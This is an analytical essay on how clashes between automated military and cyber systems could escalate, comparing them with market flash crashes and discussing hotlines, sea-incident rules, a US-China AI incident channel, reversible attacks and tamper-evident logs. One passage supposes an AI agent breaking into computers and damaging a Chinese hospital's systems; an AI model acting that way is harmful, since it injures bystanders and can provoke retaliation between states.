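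International rules could in principle bind both sides to similar limits. A draft agreement on autonomous weapons, under negotiation in Geneva in September 2026, would have required people to check targets chosen by AI before an attack. On the last day of talks, the American and Russian delegations had this requirement removed, along with a requirement that such systems behave predictably and reliably. The Ukrainian news site Главком reports this in *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, citing a Washington Post account based on three people familiar with the closed sessions. Without the predictability requirement, each side would find it harder to know when the other's weapons will fire.

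### Hotlines

Leaders in Washington and Moscow have had a direct line since 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty by mistake. President Johnson used the line to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying there only to help the ship. His message worked because the aircraft needed time to get there and Soviet forces were not set to respond automatically.

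A hotline can also help both sides stop fighting at the same time, as a ceasefire requires. In May 2025, after four days of drone and missile attacks between India and Pakistan, a senior officer from each side spoke by telephone at 3:35 p.m. Indian time. They agreed that both would stop at 5 p.m. Each side accused the other of violations that evening, but the fighting soon died down.

That call came days after the fighting began, and even the fastest call takes minutes. A hotline therefore can't stop the first exchange between two automated defences, though it may prevent a second if both governments still control their forces. It also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

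### Rules for encounters at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, sometimes passing so close that they collided. The two governments signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972. It requires ships to keep their distance while watching each other and to signal their intentions, and it forbids them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The two navies also met every year to discuss incidents.

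Such rules suit autonomous craft better than a hotline does, because programmers can build them into the software. Suppose a drone boat slows down and turns away whenever a foreign vessel comes within a kilometre. If both sides' boats do this, each approach leads to a smaller one, so the loop gain is below 1. The rule can act at machine speed because people agreed on it beforehand. The other side can also check much of it by watching how the boats move, without seeing any code.

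Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement of this kind for autonomous systems in 2021. They also suggested other confidence-building measures, which make each side's behaviour easier for the other to interpret. For example, countries could mark which craft are autonomous, or keep them out of certain areas. Closed areas are the simplest measure, because two systems that never meet can't set each other off. Marking is less obviously helpful, because an opponent who knows that no crew is at risk may be more tempted to attack, though retaliation may also be less likely.

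Dangerous incidents became less common after the 1972 agreement, which is encouraging, but US-Soviet relations were also improving at the time, and the ships had crews whose captains could make exceptions. The agreement also could not stop a deliberate confrontation. In 1988 two Soviet ships rammed two American warships in the Black Sea to challenge their presence there. An automated boat with orders to turn away would be easy to drive off with the same tactic, while one with orders to hold its position would bring back the danger of a spiral.

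### The US-China channel

On 25 September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's name for AI. China's State Council confirmed the channel the next day but said it was for "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also started a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

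The United States and China were still building their direct channel on AI in November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a speech. Each country would promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own AI models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a news item that cites the official text.

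That purpose differs from stopping a clash between weapons. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo expects a typical warning to concern an AI agent that has broken into computers in either country. He says that both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents and then agree on how serious one has to be. A company would have to notice the problem and tell its government, and officials would have to decide whether to warn the other country, so any warning would come after the incident, probably hours later.

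A warning could still matter if the agent's attack looked like the work of a government. Suppose an American company's agent damages a Chinese hospital's computers. If Washington quickly explains what happened, Beijing has less reason to retaliate. The warning would come too late, though, if an automatic Chinese cyber defence had already struck back. Beijing might also not believe it, since a government that had ordered the attack would call it an accident too.

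Bessent said Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen in November, agreeing that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this.

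Even if both governments keep the promise, it does not cover small operations, and a flash war would presumably begin with one. A warship's automatic counterattack on a single drone is hardly a major military operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, the two governments would find it hard to decide which automatic responses to restrict.

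## What can be undone after a crash, and what after an attack?

A crash can reverse when buyers return and push prices back up, as they did within minutes in 2010, and exchanges can cancel trades afterwards. If a $100 share falls to $60 and then recovers, someone who kept it has lost nothing, but someone who sold it at $60 has lost $40 unless the exchange cancels the sale.

Even when a trade made during a crash is not cancelled, the seller's loss is mostly a transfer to the buyer. A missile that sinks a ship destroys it rather than transferring it to someone else.

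### Which trades stood in 2010

After the market closed on 6 May 2010, the stock exchanges agreed to cancel all trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60 per cent away from the last price before 2:40. Schapiro, the head of the SEC, told the Senate that this affected 326 shares and funds (*Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, 2010). Nearly 21,000 trades were cancelled, according to the Lincoln Daily News, or about one in 800 of the 17 million share trades between 2:00 and 3:00.

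Many trades at very bad prices were not cancelled. Procter & Gamble fell by about 36 per cent, well short of the cut-off for cancellation, so people who sold its shares at the bottom were stuck with the price they got. Canada's regulator also used a milder remedy, letting 50 trades in a pipeline fund stand but changing their price to $9.00, according to Langton's (2010) *IIROC cancels trades in response to market volatility*.

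The American exchanges chose the 60 per cent figure only after the close, so nobody buying during the crash knew which purchases would count. A trader who bought a $100 share for $39 and sold it minutes later for $90 would have appeared to make $51. But the exchanges would then have cancelled the purchase and not the sale, leaving the trader to buy another share to replace the one it had sold. If that share cost $98, the trader would have lost $8. Had the trader originally paid $41, the purchase would have stood, for a profit of $49.

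When traders are unsure whether their trades will be cancelled, the safest response is not to buy, which can make a falling market fall further. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that firms whose programs had paused considered the risk of cancellations when deciding what to do next. The regulators drew the same lesson in their final report, in a passage that Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints. Their evidence came from interviews, so it is unclear how much buying the uncertainty prevented.

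Cancelling trades also protects careless sellers. At the U.S. Senate hearing *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010), Senator Jim Bunning called it "nothing more than a bailout of sellers" who had chosen to sell at any price. If traders expect cancellation, they have less reason to set a minimum price.

The futures exchange cancelled no E-mini trades. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explains that the exchange had a "no bust" range, within which trades would stand. This was fixed in advance at six points in either direction, or about half a per cent, and the exchange's five-second pause was meant to keep the price within it. In September 2010 the stock exchanges also adopted fixed cut-offs for cancelling trades, including one of 30 per cent for events that affect 20 or more stocks.

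### Knight Capital's losses

Those rules did little to help Knight Capital in August 2012, when its faulty system kept repeating orders it had already filled. The server that had missed the firm's update still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders switched it on.

The old program turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the emergency, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made them fail in the same way.

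In 37 of the stocks, the price moved more than ten per cent while Knight was doing over half the trading. But few moves reached 30 per cent, and press reports at the time said the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight had to get rid of its remaining positions. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that its $460 million loss brought it close to bankruptcy. Cancelling every trade would have rescued Knight at the expense of traders who had done nothing wrong and might already have sold the shares on.

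### From a jammed radio to a death

No exchange can cancel an attack, but some attacks are much easier to reverse than others. The recovery times in the table are rough.

| Effect | How to reverse it | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | The attacker switches off the jammer, and the link returns within seconds | Anything that depended on the link in the meantime |
| Data encrypted, key kept | The attacker hands over the key, and recovery takes hours to weeks | Missed work and trust in the system |
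| Data destroyed | The victim restores backups over days or weeks | Anything without a backup |
| Equipment destroyed | The owner replaces it, often after months or years | Its use until then, and the cost |
| People killed | Impossible | Their lives |

An easily reversible effect can cause a permanent one. The radar interference of 2003 did no damage itself, but it led a Patriot battery to destroy an American F/A-18 and kill its pilot.

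Encryption can also destroy data permanently if the attacker doesn't save the key, as MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Encrypted for Impact* notes. This happened with NotPetya in June 2017. Attackers hid the program in an update to tax software that many Ukrainian companies used. It encrypted their computers and displayed a ransom demand, but had no working way to restore the data even if victims paid.

NotPetya also spread by itself far beyond Ukraine. Within hours it had hit the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and the Russian oil company Rosneft. Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. The White House later estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, which would mean the attack damaged a major company in the attacker's own country. Russia denied responsibility.

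### Attacks designed to be undone

Some researchers have proposed cyber-attacks that the attacker can reverse after the fighting. Rowe (2010), in *Towards Reversible Cyberattacks*, describes four kinds:

- encrypting the victim's data and keeping the key
- scrambling programs or data according to a recorded plan
- intercepting information and storing it for later return
- displaying false error messages, so that working computers seem broken

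Reversible cyber operations could resemble jamming or a naval blockade, which an attacker can lift. Max Smeets, a researcher on cyber conflict, says in C4ISRNET's *Why reversible cyberattacks could become standard in digital warfare* (2018) that reversibility would give governments leverage over an opponent and more options that are legally acceptable. Rowe adds that a government could partly undo a counterattack that turned out too strong. In a feedback loop, undoing it would help only if the other side had not already responded to the full counterattack.

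The World Economic Forum's *There's one key advantage when it comes to cyber attacks* (2023) argues that cyber-attacks are already fairly reversible. Ransomware stopped the Colonial Pipeline, the largest American oil pipeline, for only five days in 2021, while physical damage to wind farms in Ukraine lasted for months. But the ransomware hit the company's business computers, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. The decryption tool it paid for was so slow that the company also had to rely on its own backups.

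Rowe acknowledges serious limits to reversing an attack. If an attack delays a computer that controls a hospital patient's breathing, the patient may die before anyone can reverse it. A victim may disconnect its network, which locks out the attacker who knows how to repair it, or load the wrong backups and make the damage permanent. The attack may also continue after the victim gives in. Rowe thinks this would have happened if Georgia had given in in 2008, because the attackers had planned their campaign in advance and did little to coordinate it once it began.

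In the first seconds of an attack, encryption with a saved key looks the same as encryption without one. An automatic defence has to act before the difference is clear, so it would probably respond to a reversible attack as strongly as to a destructive one. Governments might also use reversible attacks more readily, much as they take more risks with drones than with crews.

### Flight 752

At about 2 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Expecting the United States to strike back, Iran put its air defences around Tehran on high alert but kept the city's airspace open to airliners. At 6:12, Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from Tehran with 176 people on board.

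Less than two minutes later, the operator of a missile unit apparently mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. He fired 43 seconds after that, and again 30 seconds later. The aircraft crashed at 6:18, and everyone on board died. This timeline comes from the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), which takes many of the times from Iran's official report.

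The unit's direction reading was probably wrong by 105 degrees, so an airliner coming from the airport, to the southeast, would have seemed to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. Iran says that the operator tried to contact his headquarters, but the message did not get through and he fired without permission. The Canadian investigators could not confirm that he had tried to call. They mainly blame the senior officials who kept the airspace open and failed to warn airlines.

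A person decided to fire, so the case is not evidence that automation causes such errors. An automatic system given the same wrong direction would have left less time for anyone to question it. The case does show how quickly fear of an attack can lead to an irreversible mistake.

### What a rare mistake costs

Let *p* be the chance that an automatic response is a mistake, *L* the damage a mistake does, and *r* the share of the damage that can be recovered. The expected loss per response is then

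*p* × *L* × (1 − *r*).

Suppose one response in 1,000 is a mistake, each mistake does $10 million of damage, and responding automatically saves $2,000 compared with waiting for a person.

| Share recovered | Expected loss per response | Gain from automation after losses |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $500 | $1,500 |
| 80% | $2,000 | $0 |
| 0% | $10,000 | −$8,000 |

An error rate that is acceptable in the first case is far too high in the last. If nothing can be recovered, automation breaks even only if the error rate is as low as one in 5,000. It could still be worthwhile for a warship's missile defence, where a quick response may save the ship and is therefore worth much more than $2,000. Even when automation is worthwhile on average, a single loss can be too large to survive, as Knight's nearly was.

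The calculation changes much more if a mistake can start a war. Suppose one mistake in 100 starts a war that costs $100 billion. This adds 1/1,000 × 1/100 × $100 billion, or $1 million, to the expected cost of every response. Whether the other government retaliates then matters far more than whether the original $10 million can be recovered.

### Apology, compensation and silence

Governments can sometimes prevent retaliation even when people have died. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Iraq apologised, called the attack a mistake and later paid about $27 million to the sailors' families. The United States did not retaliate. But both countries saw Iran as an enemy, so Washington had good reasons to accept the apology.

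An attacker's silence can also help prevent retaliation. In September 2007 Israel bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria and did not officially admit it for more than ten years. Syria denied that the building was a reactor. Because Israel had not publicly claimed the strike, Syria's leaders would look less weak if they did not retaliate.

Without an apology, a dispute can last much longer. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet in 2015, Russia imposed economic sanctions. Relations began to recover only in June 2016, when President Erdoğan sent a letter expressing regret.

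For three days, Iran denied shooting down flight 752 before it admitted the mistake. Canada then demanded compensation, and in 2023 Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine took Iran to the International Court of Justice. None of them had threatened to attack Iran, so the incident does not show whether an admission can prevent a war.

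## Could anyone reconstruct a clash between two automated forces?

A government can apologise for a malfunction only if it knows one occurred, and the other side will want evidence before believing the apology. Investigators of two market failures had far better evidence than a military inquiry is likely to get, and still could not agree on a cause.

### Nearly perfect records

After the crash of 6 May 2010, American regulators could demand records from everyone involved, and the exchange's audit trail covered every E-mini trade. The data Kirilenko and colleagues used give times only to the nearest second, but each trade also has a sequence number, so the order of trades within a second is certain.

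The regulators still needed 147 days to produce their main report. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, they published preliminary findings on 18 May and the full account on 30 September, and an advisory committee added recommendations in February 2011. Prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao with spoofing almost five years after the crash. Economists still disagree about how much the fund's program, the fast traders and the broken link between markets each contributed. Other economists point to unusual trading in the hours before the crash, which suggested that market makers were dealing with people who knew more than they did.

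The records show who sold what and when, so few of these disputes are about that. The records cannot show what the price would have done if one of the traders had stayed out of the market.

On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 2.02 to 1.86 per cent in about six minutes, then climbed back to 1.99 per cent in five. No news explained the move. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so this was a sudden jump in price followed by a drop, the reverse of a flash crash. Investigators had even better data on this event than on the earlier crash.

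Staff from five agencies published the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015) nine months later. They knew which firm had placed each order on the main electronic markets, could rebuild the order books to the millisecond, and had 16 other days for comparison. These data let them rule out some explanations. Traders' overall holdings changed little during those minutes, and no single large order seemed to have caused the swing.

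The staff found that offers had become scarce. Banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a while they had almost no offers to sell in parts of the order book. Automated trading firms kept this gap narrow but offered smaller quantities. Just before the swing, a surge of cancelled orders slowed the futures exchange's computers, and during the swing firms traded with themselves unusually often. The staff could not tell whether either mattered, and they found no single cause.

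They called their data "an incomplete snapshot" because it left out dealers' trades with their customers, interest rate swaps and options. The omitted data may contain the explanation. But Svetlova (2022), in *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, argues that interactions between algorithms make it hard to isolate any one firm's part in such events. If so, complete records might have led to the same answer. A military inquiry could also have every log and still be unable to attribute the clash to a single system.

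### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The 2010 crash prompted American regulators to order a single record of share and options trading, the Consolidated Audit Trail, according to Grygo's *SEC Implements Cost Savings Plan for CAT System*. The SEC adopted the rule requiring it in 2012, but the system was not fully running until July 2024. It still does not cover futures such as the E-mini, where the crash began, or government bonds.

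Suppose a customer orders 1,000 shares. Her broker sends an order for 600 to one exchange, which fills it, and an order for 400 to another, then cancels the second order. The brokers and exchanges report every step, and the system joins the reports into one history using their identifying codes. When an order moves, both the sender and the receiver report it, so investigators can check one account against the other.

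Clocks are harder to match. The rules let a broker's clock differ from official US time by up to 50 milliseconds for automated orders, so two brokers' clocks can be 100 milliseconds apart. In 2014, prices in the bond and bond futures markets followed each other within about five milliseconds. Brokers' timestamps would therefore be too imprecise to show which of two fast programs acted first, although an exchange knows the order in which it processed their messages. However, since March 2026 the exchange Cboe EDGA has let firms synchronize their clocks with its own to within a billionth of a second, according to PolicyRisk's *Stock Exchange Adds Fancy Clock Sync for Precise Trading Times*.

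The records also take time to assemble. Regulators used to receive a provisional set of linked histories the day after trading. According to Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025), since late 2025 they get only the final version, at 8 a.m. on the fifth day, unless they ask for an earlier one. In March, the SEC (2026) approved an amendment that allows the system's operators to delete data more than three years old. Under the same limit, the 2010 records could have been deleted well before prosecutors charged Sarao, unless investigators had kept copies.

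Most of these cuts are meant to save money. The system took in 154 trillion records in 2024, roughly ten times the yearly volume its planners expected. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) compares the original estimate of $55.8 million a year with an initial 2025 budget of $248 million. The 2026 budget is $156 million. The system has also stopped collecting customers' names, so regulators must ask brokers for them.

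On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take over the system from the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the proposal would keep the clock rules and extend some of them to exchanges for the first time. Accounting Today's *SEC Weighs Direct Funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* had earlier reported that a change was unlikely before late 2027. Building a shared record and deciding who should run it has taken more than 14 years, even in one country with one regulator and no fighting.

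### What enemies would lack

The right-hand column of this table is reasoning, not evidence, because no public inquiry seems to have examined a clash between two automated forces.

| | Market investigators in 2010 | Investigators of a military clash |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One exchange numbered every E-mini trade | Each side uses its own clocks |
| Identity | Every E-mini trade had account numbers | A drone or cyber-attack may carry no identification, or a false one |
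| Logs | Regulators could demand them | Each side keeps its logs secret |
| Decision rules | Regulators could question the traders | Neither side reveals its rules of engagement |
| Survival | The crash destroyed no records | The fighting may destroy them |
| Honesty | Lying to investigators is a crime | A lie may win allies or avoid blame |

Rules of engagement are the orders on when a force may fire. A government that published them to prove its innocence would also show the enemy how to trigger its weapons, or how close the enemy could come without triggering them. Logs have the same drawback, because the timing of a battery's firing decisions also reveals the range of its radar.

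The two sides are also unlikely to lose records equally, and the side that suffers most may lose the logs that would support its account. A drone can transmit its log before it is shot down, but not through heavy jamming. A government that dislikes what a log contains can also falsely claim that it was destroyed in the fighting.

### Two honest logs that disagree

Suppose A's cyber defence mistakes a fault for an attack and strikes B's network at noon. B's defence strikes back one second later, and the exchange ends. B's clock is two seconds slow. For simplicity, assume that data travel instantly.

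| Event | A's clock | B's clock |
|---|---|---|
| A strikes B | 12:00:00 | 11:59:58 |
| B strikes A | 12:00:01 | 11:59:59 |

B's log uses B's clock for both events, so it correctly shows A striking first. A's log gives 12:00:00 for A's own strike, but for B's strike it copies the sending time stamped on the incoming data, much as an email carries a time set by the sender's computer. That stamp is 11:59:59, so A's log shows B striking first. Although nobody has lied, each government now has a log in which the other side struck first.

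An investigator with both sides' records could find the mistake. Let *t*₁ be the time on A's clock when A's strike left and *t*₂ the time on B's clock when it arrived. Let *t*₃ be the time on B's clock when B's strike left and *t*₄ the time on A's clock when it arrived. The difference between the clocks is then

[(*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)] / 2 = [(−2) + (−2)] / 2 = −2 seconds.

The time the data take to travel cancels out if it is the same in both directions. Computers on the internet set their clocks this way. But A doesn't know *t*₂ and B doesn't know *t*₄, so neither can do this calculation alone.

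Two seconds is a large but plausible error for forces that take their time from navigation satellites. GPS time is currently 18 seconds ahead of civil time, so a programmer who confuses the two will introduce an 18-second error. Much smaller errors can also matter. In February 1991, after a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia had run for about 100 hours, a rounding error had put its measure of time off by a third of a second. Its radar searched for an incoming Scud in the wrong place, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers.

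### Hours to decide

Leaders cannot wait for both sides' logs, as historians can, before deciding whether to retaliate. Their decision may depend on whether the other government ordered the attack or lost control of a machine.

India and Pakistan faced this problem on 9 March 2022, when an unarmed Indian cruise missile crossed the border and crashed in Pakistan. India said nothing publicly for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Pakistan asked for a joint inquiry, and India refused. In August, India's own inquiry blamed officers who had not followed procedures, and the air force dismissed three of them. Even the missile's owner had changed its explanation after five months. Pakistan did not retaliate, but only one missile had landed and it had killed nobody. After an exchange between two automated forces, Pakistan's leaders would have had many more events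 to interpret and more pressure to respond.

A telephone call from the other side may not help much. To use invented numbers, suppose B's president thinks a malfunction and a deliberate attack are equally likely, and that governments would claim a malfunction after 90 per cent of real malfunctions and 60 per cent of deliberate attacks. If A's president calls to say it was a malfunction, the call raises the probability of a malfunction only from 50 to 60 per cent.

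Suppose A also sends a record that it could produce after 90 per cent of real malfunctions but could fake after only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks. If the record and the call are independent evidence, the chance that the incident was a malfunction rises to 93 per cent. The usefulness of a record in a crisis depends on how hard it would be for a guilty government to fake.

### An airliner investigated twice

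The shootdown of Korean Air Lines flight 007 is a rare military incident that outsiders investigated first without the main records and then with them. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down the airliner after it strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. The Soviet government said the plane had been spying. Within days, President Reagan called the shootdown a "crime against humanity."

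The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, published its report that December. Its investigators did not have the flight recorders and got little help from Moscow. They established that the aircraft had drifted further and further from its route, and they found no sign that the crew knew. They suggested two navigation mistakes but could not tell which the crew had made.

Soviet searchers had recovered the recorders that autumn, and Moscow kept them secret for nine years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia handed over the tapes, along with recordings of Soviet military communications. ICAO's second report, in 1993, established that the autopilot had held a constant compass heading for more than five hours instead of following the programmed route. It also found that Soviet commanders had assumed the plane was an American reconnaissance aircraft and had not done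 everything they could to identify it.

With the tapes, the investigators could reject both the spying story and the claim that the Soviet command had knowingly destroyed an airliner. They still couldn't say whether the crew had left the autopilot in the wrong mode or switched it to the right one too late, or why an experienced crew had failed to notice the error for five hours. These findings came ten years after leaders had needed them, and only because the Soviet Union had collapsed.

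### Making a record that an enemy might believe

Recorders on automated weapons could store what the sensors detected, which software version was running and whether a person approved each shot. To make tampering detectable, the recorder gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone later changes an entry and the fingerprints are recalculated, the stored fingerprints for that entry and all later ones no longer match.

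The owner could still recalculate the whole chain, so the recorder would also send its latest fingerprint to a neutral country, perhaps once a minute. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the log's contents, but once the neutral country has it, nobody can rewrite the earlier entries unnoticed. After a one-second clash, a government would have at most a minute to falsify its log. That is too little time for people to invent a story, but software written in advance could do it.

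This method protects a log from later changes but does not make it accurate. The recorder will preserve a false radar track or timestamps from a clock that is two seconds slow. The log also won't contain an order a general gave by telephone.

A variation would let a government disclose part of a log and prove that it belongs to the sealed original. The government could release the ten seconds around a launch and keep its radar's other records secret. But the missing parts may change the meaning of what is released. In 1983, five days after the shootdown of Korean Air Lines Flight 007, the United States played recordings of the Soviet fighter pilots to the UN Security Council and said that there had been no warning shots. A few days later, after further work on the tapes, it conceded that the pilot had reported firing his cannon. Two governments could prevent selective disclosure by agreeing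 beforehand which minutes each would have to release.

Those recordings came from a third-party sensor, a listening station in Japan, and put enough pressure on Moscow that it admitted the shootdown that same day. Neutral satellites could similarly confirm within minutes where a missile came from, but they could not show why a program had launched it, and they would miss most jamming and cyber-attacks. Publishing a recording also puts the sensor's owner at a disadvantage, because it reveals what the sensor can pick up. Soviet forces reportedly changed their radio frequencies afterwards.

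Prior notice of tests is easier to arrange and helps sooner. If A has announced a drone test in a marked area, B has reason to suspect a malfunction when a drone flies out of it. But the notice has to reach the people, or the software, that will react. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile attack, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. An attacker could also announce a test as cover, so notice works best with a limit on how many craft may take part.

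Of these remedies, only a joint inquiry would bring together both logs, which are needed to calculate the difference between the clocks. But it would also be the slowest, and India's refusal in 2022 suggests that governments will resist opening their weapons to an enemy's experts. The two sides could instead give their sealed logs to a small neutral team allowed to publish only the order of events and whether a person had approved the first shot. If they appointed the team and agreed on a log format in peacetime, the team might have a provisional answer within hours.
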